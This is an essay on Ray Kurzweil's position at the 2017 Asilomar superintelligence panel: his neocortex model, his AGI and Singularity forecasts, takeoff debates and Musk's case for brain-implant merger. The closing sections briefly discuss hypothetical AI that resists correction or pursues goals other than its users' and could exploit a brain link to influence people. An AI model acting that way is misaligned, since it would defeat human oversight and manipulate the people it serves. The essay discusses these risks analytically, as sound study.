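# Ray Kurzweil on the 2017 Asilomar superintelligence panel

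## The panel and the position Kurzweil brought to it

"Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?" was a one-hour panel discussion held on 7 January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Nine speakers told the moderator, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, what they expected and what they wanted to happen if researchers build an AI as capable as a person. One was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a director of engineering at Google, best known for his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil expected superintelligence as firmly as anyone on the stage, but he saw it as an extension of people rather than a rival to them, and this view explains much of how he differed from the other panelists.

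### The conference and the panel

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, organised the meeting under the name Beneficial AI 2017. It was a sequel to a conference in Puerto Rico two years earlier. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop for researchers with grants from the Institute, followed by a conference of two and a half days. Friday was mostly about economics, and Sunday about law, policy and ethics. On Saturday, the speakers discussed human-level AI in the morning and superintelligence in the afternoon. The afternoon session opened with talks by Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, Nick Bostrom and Jaan Tallinn. Kurzweil's panel followed, then a second panel on technical research. In between, the attendees argued over the wording of what became the Asilomar AI Principles.

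Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Bart Selman of Cornell were academic computer scientists. Demis Hassabis had founded DeepMind, which Google later bought. Elon Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX and had ties to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later helped found the Future of Life Institute and, as CSER (2017) mentions, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The two philosophers were Bostrom of Oxford, who wrote *Superintelligence*, and David Chalmers of New York University, who works on consciousness. The other panelists were Sam Harris, an author with degrees in philosophy and neuroscience, and Kurzweil.

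Half of the ten people on stage had helped to plan the event or pay for it, so they were hardly a neutral sample of opinion. Tegmark, Russell and Selman sat on the scientific organising committee, and Musk and Tallinn were among the sponsors.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Superintelligence goes further. Bostrom defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The Future of Life Institute has since used a slightly different definition in a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* quotes that definition as an AI system that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive ...". A program that beats every human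 at Go falls far short of both definitions. Bostrom's allows an intellect to have any physical basis, so a person whose thinking ran partly on machines could count as a superintelligence. The newer definition separates AI systems from humans, and Kurzweil rejects that division.

### The opening round, and how we know about it

Tegmark began with quick questions that allowed three answers: yes, no, or "it's complicated". Pepping (2017), in *AI Superintelligence*, puts this round in the first three minutes of the video. All nine panelists thought superintelligence was possible. Tegmark then asked whether it would actually happen. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think...* has the fullest account of the answers. Everyone said yes without hesitating, except Musk, who was clearly joking, and Bostrom, who said "probably". Harris thought only a catastrophe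 or some other world-changing event would prevent it. Reporters noted no qualification to Kurzweil's yes.

The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) gives a simpler account, in which every panelist answered yes and Musk only pretended to disagree. The account that includes a "probably" is more believable, because a reporter in a hurry is more likely to drop the word than to invent it.

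The panelists' first shared answer commits them to very little, only that no law of nature rules out superintelligence. The second is an actual forecast, but it came from people who had mostly worked or written on the subject for years, and the wider conference was less united. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, a Slate Star Codex post by an attendee, recalls prominent researchers in the audience who had publicly doubted superintelligence.

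The same blogger attributes the scarcity of first-hand reporting to conference policy, which discouraged attendees from describing who said what so that nobody would worry about how their remarks would look in print. The organisers called this arrangement "FrieNDA", and Conn explains that they posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. The panel video was public within weeks. Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017), a page on his own site, is dated 30 January, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) followed on 2 February.

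Nearly everything in print about the panel goes back to that video. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) quotes or paraphrases a few sentences from Kurzweil. Big Think gives useful timestamps for speakers' remarks, but it covers Musk far more than Kurzweil and wrongly places DeepMind at MIT. Such short quotations can establish that Kurzweil made a point on stage, but they seldom show how he argued for it. Readers looking for his arguments have to turn to his talks and interviews from around the same time, where the other panelists were not present to respond.

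### Kurzweil's morning talk and his model of the brain

Kurzweil had already spoken that morning, between Hassabis and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI researcher. Their session covered whether, when and how human-level AI will happen, and what obstacles remain. Kurzweil's talk is online only as a video, while LeCun's also has slides. The closest written source is MIT's *Ray Kurzweil*, a lecture from early 2018 on the same question of how to build a machine that thinks as people do. It was a different talk for a different audience, so it can't be used to establish his wording in January 2017. He can be assumed with some confidence to have held its central idea by then, because he traces it to a paper he wrote in 1962 and had published a book about it in 2012.

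The idea concerns the neocortex, the thin outer layer of the brain where, on Kurzweil's account, we do our thinking. Its regions do different jobs, such as handling simple features of images or recognising faces, so most neuroscientists of the early 1960s inferred that they worked on different principles. Vernon Mountcastle examined the regions in autopsies and found the same repeating pattern everywhere. Kurzweil took this as a hint that the brain uses one method for everything. He found another hint in the alphabet, which people can recite forwards but not backwards unless they learn the reverse order as a new sequence.

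From such hints he developed a model of the neocortex. In his model, it consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each, or some 30 billion neurons in all. Each module learns one simple pattern, always as a sequence. The output of one module serves as input to another, forming a hierarchy with complicated ideas above simple ones. Mammals have had a neocortex for some 200 million years. About two million years ago our ancestors gained perhaps 20% more of it, and Kurzweil holds that this extra tissue went to the top of the hierarchy. Because the hierarchy narrows towards the top, this modest addition doubled or tripled the number of levels, and language, art and music followed.

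If that is right, human minds surpass ape minds because we have more of the same material in the right place, and engineers could add still more. Kurzweil's expectation that people will merge with AI comes from this idea.

It also shaped his work at Google. Kurzweil said at MIT that in 2012 he asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to invest in a company he had started a couple of weeks earlier, and Page offered to buy it if Kurzweil would do the work at Google. It was his first job; until then he had made his living from his own inventions, including a reading machine for the blind. His team at Google worked on language and produced Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. He chose language because he accepts the Turing test as a measure of human-level AI. In the test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. He thinks no simple trick will get a machine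 through a properly run test.

Kurzweil thought that deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, lacked the brain's hierarchy and was weaker for it. Such networks needed something like a billion examples, while a person may learn from one or two, and they could not explain their answers. A program can generate its own examples for Go because the rules are simple, but it cannot do this for language. Kurzweil saw little use in the billions of sentences already available because nobody had annotated them. This turned out to be wrong, since later language models learned a great deal from plain text by predicting the next word, which requires no annotation.

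Kurzweil himself points out a central gap in the model's neuroscience. Nobody fully understands how the neocortex determines which modules to connect, and so how it forms the hierarchy his account mostly relies on. Even an engineer who accepted the whole lecture would not know how to build such a system. Kurzweil had other grounds for his confidence that someone would build one fairly soon.

### The law of accelerating returns

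That source is what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In a text for the online magazine Edge, he derives it from the observation that technology, like biological evolution, builds on itself. Each generation of tools helps to make the next, so progress speeds up. The law covers only information technologies. Their capacity and their performance for a given price grow exponentially, doubling at roughly regular intervals.

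Kurzweil gave his favourite illustration of exponential growth in November 2017 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. Seven years into the Human Genome Project, halfway through, researchers had sequenced 1% of the genome. Critics calculated that at this rate the job would take 700 years. Kurzweil thought it was nearly done, because the amount sequenced had been doubling every year and 1% is seven doublings away from 100% (2⁷ is 128). The project finished seven years later. The edited version in Wired, *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics* (Thompson, 2017), opens with this example.

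Such a process can also look far from finished to the people involved when it is nearly done. After five of the seven remaining years, the project would have sequenced only 32% of the genome. Kurzweil thinks we misjudge these cases because our brains evolved to extrapolate in straight lines, which worked well enough for hunters predicting where an animal would be in a minute.

We cannot tell from the genome example when to expect doubling. Kurzweil and his critics started from the same figure, 1% after seven years, but the critics assumed that progress would continue by a constant amount each year, while Kurzweil assumed a constant ratio. He was right about the genome. He will be right about another technology only if the ratio holds there too, and such ratios do not hold forever in the physical world. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, stop multiplying when the grass runs short.

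The usual description of such growth is the logistic curve, X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the curve is almost exactly exponential. After the midpoint it flattens towards M, forming an S shape. Early data that fit an exponential well will therefore usually fit an S-curve just as well, and someone on the steep part of the curve cannot tell from the data alone how much growth is left.

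Kurzweil accepts that growth in any single technology eventually stalls. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, written around 2001, he answers that a new technology then takes over. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer keep the vacuum. Transistors, which work on another principle, then started a new S-curve. He counts five such stages in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He argues that the overall trend across these S-curves stays exponential, and that the pressure to find a successor grows as each technology nears its limit.

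He was replying to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had complained in The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* that these histories group things that other people would keep separate, and who suspected him of choosing the points that fit. Kurzweil challenged him to name a calculating device from 1901 that gave better value than one from 2001. This doesn't quite answer the complaint, because it shows that computers improved enormously, which nobody denied, but not that they improved as regularly as the graphs suggest. Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 1981 he had projected the price-performance of computing from data going back to the 1890 census, and that 36 years later it stood where he had said it would. This is better evidence, because a forecast is much harder to rig than a curve through old points.

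The reply still doesn't establish a law. Pressure to find a successor technology gives engineers a reason to look for one but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Kurzweil concedes that transport is at the top of its S-curve, and explains that better communication has removed much of the need to travel. That may be right, but it means that a successor may not arrive, and that we learn which technologies are exceptions only afterwards.

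*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, takes Kurzweil to be claiming that the law makes the Singularity inevitable, meaning the point around 2045 when merging with AI has multiplied human intelligence enormously. He does talk that way at times, and likes to point out that neither world war left a mark on his graph of computing. This may be why he saw no need for the exception Harris made in Tegmark's opening round. Yet when a student at MIT pressed him on catastrophes that could overwhelm every trend at once, he granted that an event of that size might badly disrupt the long decline in violence, and called it something "we need to deal with".

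Even if computing power kept growing exponentially, that alone would not produce a mind. Kurzweil argued that software also improves exponentially. He cited a government study of 23 classical engineering problems in which, over a decade, better hardware had brought gains of about 1,000-fold and better algorithms about 26,000-fold. But people already knew how to state those problems and score the solutions. Human-level AI, which he expected by 2029, also required someone to discover how to organise the computation, and it is not obvious that such discoveries come at an exponential rate.

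## When human-level AI arrives and how fast superintelligence follows

Forecasting superintelligence requires estimating when human-level AI will arrive and how long the takeoff from there to superintelligence will last. These estimates are largely independent. For example, someone can expect human-level AI to take a hundred years and superintelligence to follow a week later. At Asilomar, Tegmark asked the panel about the takeoff. Several people who wrote about the answers mistook them for arrival dates, which made the panelists sound far more certain that superintelligence was close than they were.

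### The answers on takeoff

Marketing AI Institute correctly reports that Tegmark asked how long superintelligence would take once human-level AI existed. Several panelists said years and others said days. Musk thought that once AI was as smart as the most inventive human, it could overtake all of humanity combined in "a matter of days". 33rd Square describes years as the consensus and Musk as playing to the crowd. None of these accounts identifies Kurzweil's answer. 33rd Square reports that he suggested a slow takeoff might be better, but that is a preference, not a forecast.

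Big Think took the same answers as predictions of when superintelligence would arrive, which would mean that someone on the panel expected it before the end of January 2017. But a panelist who answered "years" could have believed that human-level AI was half a century away. Guerreschi, in *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, wrote that all the panelists thought superintelligence might be only years or a decade away, and used this to argue for international regulation. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, wrote that the nine agreed it was inevitable "and not far away", and then argued against them. Guerreschi and Kelly used the panel for opposite purposes, but both made its views sound more alarming than they were.

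A crude calculation shows how fast Musk's ten-day takeoff would be. If intelligence simply added up across people, which it surely doesn't, going from one person's intelligence to that of all 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 would take about 33 doublings. To do that in ten days, an AI would have to double its intelligence every seven hours or so. Nobody can build chips that fast, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from the AI improving its own software or spreading to existing computers. Musk said only that a takeoff this fast "could" happen, and the dates he gave in April 2024 left room for a slower one. Fortune (2024) reports that he expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and smarter than all humans within five years.

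Hassabis said that how fast superintelligence would follow depended on which architecture delivered human-level AI, according to Nature World News (2017). The site is careless (it credits the video to the wrong institute), but the answer makes sense. If the first human-level system needs all the computing power its owner can buy, it can't grow much until somebody builds more. If it needs only a small part of that power, it could expand at once. Bostrom preferred a slow transition but doubted that developers racing to be first would allow one.

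Selman expected machines to pass people in some areas well before others, in "an uneven process", which complicates the question of how soon superintelligence follows human-level AI. Suppose machines overtake us at chess, then at Go, and then in everything else over the following decades. By the time they match us in the last field, they will already be far ahead in most of the others, so a system that has only just reached human level across the board will be close to superintelligent. The takeoff would then look extremely short, even though progress had not sped up.

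### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's dates come from his books and talks, and he doesn't give them on stage in any account of the panel. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI by 2029. He often recalls, as he did in a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, that Stanford held a conference about the prediction. By his account, about 80% of the several hundred experts there agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a century. He predicts the Singularity for 2045 and says that by then people who have merged with AI will have a million times their present intelligence.

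A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, so reaching it in the 16 years between the two dates requires a doubling about every ten months. This is faster than the hardware trend Kurzweil relies on. In a 2024 conversation at the South by Southwest festival, transcribed in Coconote's *Insights from Ray Kurzweil on AI Future*, he said that the computation available for a given price doubles every 1.4 years. Over 16 years, that is an increase of 2^(16/1.4), or about 2,800-fold. Better software would have to supply the remaining factor of about 360. Kurzweil believes that software improves as fast as hardware. If so, the combined increase would pass a million-fold around 2043, within the 16 years.

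But these doublings measure computation, and Kurzweil presents the result as a gain in intelligence. Kelly once asked him for evidence that AI itself improves exponentially. Kurzweil replied by email that AI advances by levels. Each new level in the hierarchy takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms, so exponential progress adds levels at a steady pace. If each level needed ten times as much computation as the one below it, for example, a millionfold increase would add six levels. That could still matter a great deal, given what Kurzweil thinks a few extra levels did for our ancestors, but few people would call it a millionfold gain in intelligence.

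Kurzweil hasn't always used that multiple either. AI Myths, a website critical of such forecasts, quotes him putting the gain by 2045 at a billionfold, which would take 30 doublings, or about one every six months. He later cut the gain to a millionfold but kept the year. The multiple therefore looks more like shorthand for "enormously" than a calculated figure.

The 16 years between Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and the Singularity (2045) are not really a takeoff in the panel's sense. In an October 2024 interview, Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, asked him why the Singularity should take so long if AI reaches human level in 2029 and keeps doubling. Kurzweil answered that 2045 is about people, who by then will have merged with AI and changed beyond anything we can picture. He expects machines to pass us much sooner. At South by Southwest he defined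 AGI as one computer that can do everything any human can do, and no single person comes near that. By Bostrom's definition, superintelligence could therefore arrive on Kurzweil's timetable only a few years after human-level AI, or even along with it. When Diamandis asked whether he believed in a hard takeoff of the kind Musk had described, Kurzweil said no, because he expected exponential growth throughout and no sudden jump.

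### A year against a range

For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, in its June 2017 issue, IEEE Spectrum asked Kurzweil and Bostrom when human-level AI would arrive. This was five months after the panel. Kurzweil wrote that by 2029 computers would "match and then quickly exceed" people in the areas where people were still ahead. Bostrom thought human-level AI within "a small number of decades" was credible, with great uncertainty in both directions.

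Kurzweil and Bostrom agreed about hardware. Bostrom guessed that the cortex performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and thought machines would roughly match it before too long. He was uncertain when human-level AI would arrive because he found progress in algorithms harder to predict. Kurzweil thinks he can predict that progress too, so he names a year, 2029, which also falls within Bostrom's range. Kurzweil's forecast is more informative than Bostrom's if it comes true, but also much more likely to be wrong.

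Others who replied to the magazine predicted much later dates. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought machines might need 20 to 50 years to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought a machine as intelligent and conscious as a human was well over a century away, and added that it would not come in Kurzweil's lifetime.

### How anyone would know

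About five minutes into the panel, Kurzweil said that people dismiss every advance as not really AI, and gave chess, Go and self-driving cars as examples. He said they would dismiss AGI too, and that by the time the controversy settled we would realise that "it's been around for a few years". He was describing the delay between the arrival of AGI and general agreement that it has arrived. Big Think introduces this as the view that AI will be here before we know it, which makes it sound like a prediction of an early date.

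The habit he described is real. Many people once thought that playing chess well required something close to general intelligence, but when computers began to beat grandmasters, they called it mere search. They had a point, because a program that beats the world champion at chess can't follow a recipe or comfort a child. We learned that chess takes much less general ability than we had supposed. The people who dismissed such systems were right every time that they weren't AGI. Given that record, we have good reason to expect an argument when someone announces AGI, but not to expect the doubters to be wrong.

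The remark makes the 2029 forecast somewhat harder to falsify. If most experts deny at the end of 2029 that AGI exists, Kurzweil can reply that they will eventually accept it. But at South by Southwest he expected general acceptance two or three years after the first claims, so he could no longer give that reply after about 2033. His definition also helps his critics, because if AGI must do everything that any human can do, one clear failure shows that it hasn't arrived. Forecasters in trouble usually lower the standard or postpone the date, but Kurzweil has raised the standard and kept the date. His 1999 forecast required only that a computer pass the Turing test, which he now thinks matters less because a computer would have to hide how much it knows to pass for a person.

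Kurzweil did not mention the opposite mistake of announcing AGI too early, which people can make because a fluent machine impresses them or because they are selling one. In 2024 he said that some people already thought GPT-4 passed the Turing test, but he still predicted 2029.

### Harris on distant dates

Many people stop worrying when they hear that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away. Harris called this the "illusion that the time horizon matters". A long wait is reassuring only if we know that learning to build such a system safely will take less time, and we can't infer that from the length of the wait. Tegmark, who moderated the panel, makes nearly the same case in *Life 3.0* (2017). He argues that some safety problems may take decades to solve, so it is prudent to start on them now, whatever the arrival date.

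This argument works well against Brooks, who told IEEE Spectrum that he had no qualms because the world will have changed too much in a century for worry to be useful now. It doesn't seem to apply to Kurzweil, who never took comfort in the idea that human-level AI was far off and predicted it within twelve years.

But twelve years should make Harris's question more pressing, and Kurzweil's reasons for calm depend on an answer to it. In Barcelona, when the moderator asked whether people might lose control of AI, Kurzweil replied that we get more powerful methods for dealing with problems as we generate more problems. This assumes that S shrinks as T runs out. Better AI may shorten some of the work by helping people test and monitor AI, but that help may not come in time. Past success with other technologies is weak evidence that it will, because those technologies could not resist correction.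 Kurzweil has replaced an assumption about dates with one about relative speeds, and Harris could fairly ask him what supports it.

### What researchers expected, and what has happened since

At the time of the panel, most researchers thought 2029 was much too early. Tegmark reports a poll of AI researchers at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, where the median date for human-level AI was 2055 and some guessed hundreds of years or more. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. They expected the automation of all human jobs to take about 120 years, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Because the answers changed so much with the wording,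 they are not a firm basis for any date.

In the same survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level. So in 2016 most of the field thought even a two-year takeoff was unlikely, and Musk's estimate of days was far outside its expectations.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers and almost identical questions, which makes it the best comparison. The researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2047, fourteen years earlier than the date from the survey seven years before.

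The newest large survey appears to give Kurzweil less support. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May 2026, gives a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Both dates assume that AGI comes before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the even-odds date without this assumption is later. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost.

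The question was also about when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and Kurzweil himself says such recognition comes late. But a lag of two or three years explains very little of the two-decade gap between his forecast and the experts', so they really did disagree with him.

The experts may also have underestimated the pace of progress. They were asked to predict the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success on a benchmark run by METR, an independent evaluator. Their median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, and in December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI Futures Project's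 *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes forecasters who were about right on the benchmarks of 2025 and who, like Kurzweil, expect an early date. Their median for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. They had chosen to take part in a survey on AI progress, so they may lean towards early dates, and skill at predicting benchmarks needn't carry over to AGI.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis, who was on the panel, saw a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, and NDTV reported that he predicted it within three to four years. Musk, also a panelist, said in 2024 that he expected AI smarter than the smartest human within two years. According to Diamandis, Musk has called Kurzweil conservative. "Nobody really took it seriously until now," Kurzweil said at a dinner held by TIME. In Barcelona he repeated his 2029 prediction for AGI and called 2045 a conservative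 estimate.

The controversy Kurzweil foresaw on the panel has begun. Fortune reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks we are already moving past human-level AI towards superintelligence, while Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. Both run companies that sell AI, so both have a stake in the question, but Hassabis has the better case on Kurzweil's definition. One of the gaps Hassabis names is the ability to learn from very few examples. People do this all the time, so a system that can't do it can't yet do everything that any human can. Kurzweil complained about the same weakness in deep learning.

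The 2029 forecast is still open, with three years to run, and it looks far more plausible than it did to most researchers in 2017. The takeoff forecasts are harder to check because there is no agreed starting point for measuring them. The uneven process Selman described is already visible. Current models can answer questions on almost any subject in seconds, which no person can do, but they still learn some things less readily than a child.

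## Merging with AI

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is about people who have merged with AI, so it depends on what counts as merging. The word covers three things. People already use external devices, such as phones, to remember and calculate for them. A brain–computer interface, which passes signals directly between a brain and a computer, would let them do this without a screen or keyboard. Machines might also take over thinking that neurons do now, until little of a person's thought was biological. A person can use a phone without ever getting an implant, and a paralysed man who moves a cursor with an implant still does all his thinking with neurons. Kurzweil treats all three as one continuous process. Musk, who argued for merger on the panel, was mostly interested in the interface.

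### From phones to the cloud

Big Think and Guerreschi quote Musk's panel remarks about merging people with machines, but they quote Kurzweil only on other subjects. Kurzweil's case for merging comes from his talks, interviews and books.

Ten months after the panel, Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that phones are already "brain extenders". He compared them to the tool that first let us reach fruit on a higher branch. He said later devices will go inside our bodies and brains, but called the difference between inside and outside "an arbitrary distinction".

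Chalmers had helped write the best-known argument for this. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and Andy Clark imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook and always trusts it. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. If they are right, a phone can be part of its owner's mind too, and it hardly matters where the device is. But Otto wrote the notebook himself, and he alone decides where to go. An AI system that chose the museum for him would be much harder to count as part of Otto, even if it were inside his skull.

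Kurzweil expects the next step, a link from the neocortex to the cloud, in the 2030s. In his books, he describes robots the size of blood cells that enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it wirelessly to simulated neocortex on remote computers. He compares this to how our ancestors gained extra neocortex, and expects it to lead to "new forms of communication" as profound as music.

In this version, a person's mind then becomes mostly artificial without a machine replacing the person at any one moment. This happens because the amount of neocortex in a skull is fixed, while computing power in the cloud keeps growing. If the two contribute equally to someone's thinking in one year and the artificial part then doubles annually, after ten years it does 99.9% of the thinking, although the person has lost no neurons.

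The 99.9% figure is right only if the cloud's thinking is part of the person's own. A library holds far more information than any of its readers, but that doesn't mean it does 99.9% of their thinking.

### Musk's bandwidth argument

About 34 minutes into the panel, Musk said that "everyone is already superhuman, and a cyborg", because anyone with an internet link has powers that an American president lacked 30 years earlier. He and Kurzweil agree on this, but Musk thought the connection to these devices was too slow. As Big Think quotes him, the cortex and the limbic system, an older set of brain structures involved in emotion, work together well because they have good bandwidth, but the bandwidth to the third, digital layer of phones and computers is weak. In Guerreschi's loose transcription, the constraint is "particularly in the output". We can take in a picture at a glance, but we have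 to reply with our fingers, which Musk called "meat sticks".

Musk had proposed a digital layer at the Code Conference in 2016. According to Digital Trends, he hoped it might save humanity from becoming something like a pet to superintelligence. On the panel, he named a fast interface as one of two conditions for a good future, the other being wide access to AI. If we met both, he said, AI would be "tied to our will". The Verge Today's *Elon musk human machine symbiosis self driving cars* reports that in February 2017, a month after the panel, he estimated that machines communicate at a trillion bits per second and people typing on phones at about ten. A fast interface, he said, "maybe solves the control problem", the problem of keeping AI under human control.

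Musk and Kurzweil expect similar devices but want them for different reasons. Kurzweil wants more neocortex so that we can think thoughts we can't think now, while Musk wants a faster channel between brain and computer so that we can keep up with machines that think for themselves. Kurzweil doesn't see AI as an opponent, and he regards merger as the expected course of progress, already under way. Musk told the panel that we were heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilisation, and he treats merger as something we must achieve to make superintelligence bearable. In 2020 he gave the mission statement of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as "If you can't beat em, join em", according to *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute.

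### What implants can do in 2026

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. The first person to receive its brain implant was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. Vance's *The Merge* describes the operation on 28 January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Arbaugh could then move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

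Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have since taken part in Neuralink's studies. The implant is still experimental, but in November 2026 the company announced that the US regulator had approved a pivotal trial, the stage that can provide evidence to support selling a device. People with ALS, a paralysing disease, may be eligible.

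Neuralink's fastest cursor control so far is 11.32 bits per second, Antipov (2026) reported in October in *Рекорд мозга* ("Brain record"). Choosing the right square from a grid of about a thousand conveys about ten bits, so this is a little more than one such choice per second. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, attributes the progress to software that Neuralink trained on 50,000 hours of brain signals, and says the speed is higher than that of healthy people. The result is remarkable for someone who can't use a mouse, though it is almost exactly the rate that Musk complained about in 2017.

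Neuralink gave Arbaugh's best speed in 2024 as 8 bits per second. If that pace continued, the rate would double about every five years, and a thousandfold gain would take half a century. Two records are too few to establish a trend, and better electrodes could speed things up. But *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, gives a reason to expect little more. It compares tasks as different as typing, playing Tetris and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, and finds that people work at about ten bits per second in all of them. If that is the speed of deliberate thought, the brain will soon limit the speed of an implant that bypasses the fingers. Bostrom had made a similar point about input in *Superintelligence*. The retina already sends the brain about ten million bits per second, so the limit is the brain's capacity to make sense of data, which a faster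 connection would not increase.

Other implants translate attempted speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used one independently every day for two years and works full time. A permanent link would also have to last for decades. Paradromics (2026), another implant company, announced stable recordings over more than four years, though only in two sheep.

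These devices read movements and words that a brain has already planned. None adds neocortex, which Kurzweil's timetable requires within the next thirteen years. His position hasn't changed. In a talk transcribed on the LifeArchitect site, he says that powerful computers will soon fit in a blood cell and that this is how we will "fully merge". Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, while Kurzweil's model of the neocortex has about 300 million modules. Reaching one electrode per module would take 18 doublings. Even at the pace he gives for computing, one doubling every 1.4 years, that would take until about 2051.

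Kurzweil could reply that threads and electrodes belong to an old S-curve and that blood-cell-sized robots will start a new one, but none of these companies is testing such robots in people. AI may well speed up the engineering, but doctors will still have to wait to see how their patients fare. Neuralink took nearly three years to get from its first patient to approval for a pivotal trial, and healthy people will presumably demand stronger evidence of safety than paralysed people do. A link to the cloud in the 2030s therefore looks much less likely than human-level AI by 2029.

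### Whether merger would make AI safe

Musk's claim that merger would keep AI tied to human will rests on four premises:

1. Fast interfaces will be in use before superintelligence arrives.
2. In a merged mind, the human part will still decide what the whole pursues.
3. Nearly everyone will be able to merge.
4. Nobody will build a more powerful AI that is not merged with anyone.

The first conflicts with both men's dates. Kurzweil puts human-level AI in 2029 and the link to the cloud in the following decade, and he expects machines to pass us well before 2045. In 2018 Musk said in Axios' *Elon Musk* that the kind of interface he wanted was "probably on the order of a decade" away. By 2024 he expected AI smarter than all of humanity by about 2029. Musk's two forecasts leave roughly a year to operate on several billion people. Kurzweil can answer that merger has already begun, because phones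 count as part of it. But then we already have whatever protection merger offers, and a phone doesn't give its owner control over the AI it connects to.

Russell doubted the whole approach in *Human Compatible* (2019). He suggested that if we need brain surgery merely to survive our own technology, we have probably made a mistake earlier.

Musk bases the second premise on the brain, where a simple part can direct a clever one. The limbic system is simpler than the cortex, yet much of our cleverest thinking serves hunger, lust and fear. But the two evolved together, in bodies that survived or died as a whole, whereas a company would train the digital layer separately. Even in the brain, the older limbic system doesn't always control behavior, since people fast, take vows of celibacy and use contraception. In Kurzweil's version, the artificial neocortex would sit at the top of the hierarchy,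 with our most abstract ideas, presumably including those about what is worth doing.

A faster interface would help with part of this. Musk Wiki's *human ai symbiosis* collects later remarks in which Musk compares a person with slow output to a tree, because nobody can tell what a tree wants. With much faster output, he argues, we could "better align collective human will with AI". This is plausible where an AI system would go wrong by misunderstanding us, but it doesn't help with a system that understands us and pursues something else. For the human part to steer, the digital layer must already be trying to do what the person wants, which is the alignment problem Musk hoped the interface would solve. A fast connection into the cortex would also give a misaligned system a more direct way to influence us than text on a screen.

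Kurzweil does not promise that the human part will be in control. He told Thompson that "intelligence is inherently uncontrollable" and that no subroutine will keep an AI benign. His strategy, which he admits is not foolproof, is for people to practise the values they want the future to have, because future society will be "an enhancement of who we are". This claim is more modest than Musk's and more defensible. It gives a reason to expect some continuity between our values and those of our successors, but that continuity would extend to cruelty and ambition, and a tyrant who had merged with AI would be much more dangerous than one who had not.

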